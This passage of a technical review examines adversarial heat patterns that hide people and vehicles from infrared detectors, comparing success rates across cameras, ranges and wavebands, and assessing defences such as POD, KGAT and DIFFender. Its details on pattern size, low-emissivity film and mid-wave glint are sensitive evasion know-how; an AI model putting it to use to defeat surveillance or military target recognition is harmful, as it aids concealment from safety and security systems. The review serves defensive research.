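A longer lens enlarges the person and the pattern equally. With a 100 mm lens on the Tau2's sensor, F rises to about 5,900 pixels. A person 77 metres away then covers 134 pixels and the 6 cm patch covers 4.6, the same as at 10 metres through the standard lens. However, the field of view narrows from 45 degrees to about 6.

A distance in metres therefore means little unless the lens is also known. Hu and colleagues give the resolution of the camera in their physical test, 384 by 288 pixels, but not its field of view. Zhu and colleagues name their two cameras but not the lenses. Both groups' results would be easier to apply to other cameras if they had also reported each person's height in pixels.

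Some effects of distance remain even with a long lens. Air lowers the contrast between patch and coat by the same factor as the contrast between person and background. The camera can stretch the remaining contrast, but this also amplifies noise. Turbulence and vibration blur fine detail first, so they should degrade a pattern of small patches more than the outline of a body.

Diffraction sets a further limit, because a lens of diameter D can't resolve angles smaller than about 1.22λ/D at wavelength λ. For a lens 100 mm across, the smallest resolvable detail at one kilometre is about 12 cm in the long-wave band (at 10 micrometres) and 5 cm in the mid-wave band (at 4 micrometres). A long-wave camera with this lens couldn't separate the coat's patches at that distance, but a mid-wave camera just might.

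At extreme range, the target has no visible shape for a heat pattern to disrupt. *Filter design for small target detection on infrared imagery using normalized-cross-correlation layer* (2020) recommends a mid-wave sensor and a field of view below 5 degrees for finding aircraft up to 10 kilometres away. Many of its targets still cover only a few pixels or less than one. If a 640-pixel sensor spans 5 degrees, each pixel covers 1.4 metres at 10 kilometres. Only the target's total brightness matters at that range, so an attacker would need classic thermal camouflage instead of a heat pattern.

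### Do patterns work on other cameras?

UPPA provides the broadest test. Hu and colleagues trained nine detectors on the FLIR ADAS images (version 1.3), optimised a pattern for each, and applied it unchanged to people in four other datasets. They also optimised new patterns for each dataset, which makes it possible to separate two causes of a low success rate:

| Test images | FLIR pattern, YOLOv3 | New pattern, YOLOv3 | FLIR pattern, mean of nine detectors | New pattern, mean of nine detectors |
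|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLIR version 2 | 43.64% | 47.27% | 57.5% | 63.4% |
| LLVIP | 41.41% | 45.45% | 65.9% | 72.1% |
| MFNet | 77.01% | 86.21% | 75.2% | 77.9% |
| M3FD | 34.27% | 35.66% | 46.3% | 52.6% |

On the original FLIR images, the YOLOv3 pattern had an ASR of 62.42%. It fell to 34.27% on M3FD, which Hu and colleagues attribute to that dataset's more varied weather and filming conditions. But a pattern made for M3FD did hardly better, so evidently very little of the drop comes from moving the pattern to a new dataset, and the people in M3FD are harder to hide from YOLOv3 with this kind of pattern. Averaged over the nine detectors, reusing the FLIR pattern lowered the ASR by only three to six points.

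Individual detectors vary much more. On LLVIP, the reused pattern hid 36.63% of people from YOLOF, a single-pass detector, while a new pattern hid 97.14%. The reused pattern did better against YOLOX, hiding 94.29% compared with 53.47% for the new one. A thorough search would have found a new pattern at least as good as the old one, so the YOLOX result suggests that the search stopped too early.

The samples are also small. YOLOv3's percentages are consistent with tests on only 55 to 143 people per dataset. The paper's average "transfer" rate of 51.75% for YOLOv3 includes the original FLIR images. Without them, it is 49.1%. ASR excludes people the detector missed before the attack, so the table doesn't show how well a detector trained on FLIR images finds people in other datasets.

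The physical tests are better evidence that a pattern can work on another sensor. Hu and colleagues prepared UPPA on Tau2 images and filmed it with an InfiRay camera. Zhu and colleagues trained their detector on Tau2 images and filmed the 3D-modelled coat with two other FLIR camera models. The coat's ASR indoors was only six points lower than in the digital test. But these were all long-wave cameras, and the people stood close to them.

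Zhu and colleagues also report digital success rates of 83.27% on KAIST and 85.58% on FLIR version 2, close to the 86.38% on the original FLIR images. This is a weaker test of transfer because, although they retrained the detector and changed the background for each dataset, they used the same 3D model of the person and coat and did not reproduce how another camera would have recorded them.

### Do defences work on other cameras?

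A successful transfer of an attack doesn't show whether a defence will transfer, because the defence has to recognise people and patterns in images unlike those it was trained on. The closest test is again by Strack and colleagues, in which POD kept its advantage against AIP when trained on FLIR images and tested on CVC-14 images.

That result may not involve a change of sensor, since Strack and colleagues don't name the camera used for CVC-14. The images were also cropped around single people, which hides most of the difference in distance and background between the two datasets.

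Zhao and colleagues say they tested knowledge-guided adversarial training (KGAT) on three datasets to check how well it generalises across infrared devices, but they trained and tested each detector on images from the same dataset. The results therefore show that a developer with labelled images from a new camera can use KGAT again, but not whether a detector hardened on one camera stays robust on another. Hu and colleagues tested the retraining against UPPA only on MFNet, so its robustness on other cameras is also untested.

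Results for DIFFender, which finds a patch and paints over it, suggest that robustness in one setting may not hold in another. In its inventors' tests on LLVIP images, it removed most of AIP's effect. But when Zhu and colleagues ran the official code against their 3D-modelled coat on FLIR backgrounds, it lowered the attack's success rate by only 10.27 points, to about 76%. PAD, another repair method, lowered it by 9.58 points.

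The change of dataset may not be the main cause. The coat has many small patches instead of one, and Zhu and colleagues don't say whether they used the version of DIFFender adapted to infrared. Still, an operator relying on the LLVIP result would have expected far better protection.

Zhao and colleagues could test this properly with little extra work, because they already have detectors trained on M3FD, FLIR and KAIST. All three datasets contain people, so they could run each detector on the other two datasets and compare it with one trained in the standard way. They would need to optimise the attack again for every combination. The camera repairs against hot lamps need separate checks, since their limits depend on how a particular camera model processes its readings.

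### Why the mid-wave band is different

Everything so far concerns long-wave cameras, but many long-range military cameras work in the mid-wave band, where sunlight matters much more. Planck's law gives these approximate values if the Sun is treated as a black body at 5,800 K:

| Radiation, W/m² | Mid-wave (3–5 µm) | Long-wave (8–14 µm) |
|---|---|---|
| Emitted by a black surface at 27 °C | 6 | 170 |
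| Arriving from the Sun, above the atmosphere | 22 | 1.5 |

In the mid-wave band, car paint with an emissivity of 0.8 would emit about 4.7 W/m² and reflect up to 4.4 W/m² of sunlight, though losses in the air reduce the reflected part a little. A sunlit panel can therefore look almost twice as bright as a shaded one at the same temperature. In the long-wave band, reflected sunlight adds only about 0.2% to the panel's brightness.

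Sunlight affects low-emissivity film most. In the shade, the film from the first worked example reads about 21 °C in either band. In direct sun, it emits only 0.6 W/m² in the mid-wave band but can reflect about 20 W/m² of sunlight. A film that looks cold on a long-wave camera because it reflects the sky might therefore look hot on a mid-wave one. Smooth film also reflects sunlight mostly in one direction, which produces solar glint, a bright flash that comes and goes as the wearer or vehicle turns. A flat enough mirror can produce glint in the long-wave band too, but scattered sunlight is negligible there.

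Insulation should work in both the long-wave and mid-wave bands because it changes the surface temperature. A patch at 17 °C on a coat at 27 °C emits about 15% less than the coat at 10 micrometres and 34% less at 4 micrometres. However, hot objects stand out more in the mid-wave band. An exhaust at 100 °C is about 2.6 times as bright as a surface at 27 °C at 10 micrometres, but about ten times as bright at 4 micrometres. On a linear grey scale, the exhaust would therefore leave fewer shades in the mid-wave band for a pattern on the cooler parts of a vehicle.

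Zhao and colleagues allow emissivity to vary with wavelength in the model behind KGAT, where the radiation that a camera records from one point is

L = ∫ S(λ) [τ(λ) ε(λ) B(λ, T) + L_path(λ)] dλ

S is the sensor's response at each wavelength, τ is the share of radiation that the air lets through, ε is the emissivity, B is black-body radiation at temperature T, and L_path is radiation from the air. The model leaves out radiation that the object reflects. This matters little for people filmed in the long-wave band, but reflected radiation is a large part of the mid-wave signal on a sunny day. A pale parked car in the sun could look brighter than a dark one with its engine running. Before using KGAT with a mid-wave camera, a developer would have to remeasure which classes are usually brighter.

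None of the defence studies described here tested mid-wave images. POD is a reasonable defence to try first because it makes no assumption about which objects are brighter, and its dark, inverted and noisy patches could represent patterns in either band. Researchers could begin with the FLIR ATR dataset, which *FDCT* (2025), a study of combining sensors, describes as 461 pairs of mid-wave and long-wave images of military and civilian vehicles. The dataset is too small to train a modern detector well, but large enough to count how often a vehicle is brighter than its background in one band and darker in the other.

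### Military images at 1 to 5 kilometres

The largest public collection for longer ranges is the US Army's target-recognition database (DSIAC). According to *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024), the Army filmed it in 2006 with commercial mid-wave infrared and visible-light cameras. It shows people and vehicles, including tanks and pickup trucks, by day and by night, at distances from 1,000 to 5,000 metres in steps of 500. The vehicles drive in circles, so every side is visible. *A Comprehensive Survey on Synthetic Infrared Image synthesis* (2024) reports that the images are 640 by 480 pixels with 16-bit values, and that the database includes weather records and the targets' temperature differences.

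The Tau2's standard lens would be useless at these ranges, since a vehicle 7 metres long spans fewer than 3 pixels at 2 kilometres. The DSIAC vehicles appear much larger in their images. *Deep Transductive Transfer Learning for Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) rescales them all to their size at 2 kilometres and uses crops of 68 by 68 pixels. If a whole vehicle fits in the crop, it spans at most 68 pixels at 2 kilometres and about 27 at 5. A sticker half a metre wide would then be fewer than 5 pixels wide at 2 kilometres and fewer than 2 at 5, so only large shapes could work as a pattern.

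Rescaling makes distant vehicles the right size but can't restore their detail, and a single score over all the rescaled crops doesn't show how accuracy changes with range. *YOLOatr* (2025), which presents a detector for military targets, more clearly separates accuracy at the training ranges from accuracy beyond them. One protocol trains and tests at the same ranges, and the other trains at shorter ranges and tests at longer ones.

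The same-range protocol probably overstates performance at a new site. Each vehicle has 18 one-minute videos, which is consistent with one daytime and one nighttime video at each of the nine distances. If so, training and test images from the same range and time of day come from the same video, where neighbouring frames are almost identical. The protocol with longer test ranges avoids this overlap, but it may underestimate performance for an operator who can collect training images at long range. The difference between the two scores therefore includes losses from both distance and unfamiliar footage.

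Day and night also need separate scores, because mid-wave images contain reflected sunlight in addition to the vehicle's own heat by day, but not at night. *Multiple View Generation and Classification of Mid-wave Infrared Images using Deep Learning* (2020) notes that the vehicles' heat is unevenly distributed and that researchers using the database can't control the range, viewing angle or light. They can still train on daytime videos and test on night-time ones at the same distance, which would isolate the effect of the time of day better than an overall average.

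DSIAC contains no adversarial heat patterns, and none of the defence studies described here used it. To test a defence, researchers could train one detector normally and another with random patches, both on videos from 1 to 2.5 kilometres, then optimise patterns against each and test both at 3 to 5 kilometres. The patterns would have to shrink and blur with the vehicle, because a sharp patch pasted onto a distant tank would contain detail that no camera could record. The MT-LB, an armoured vehicle, and the D20, an artillery piece, always appear together in the database, and one often hides part of the other. As a control, researchers could measure how much accuracy the detectors lose to this ordinary obstruction at the same range.
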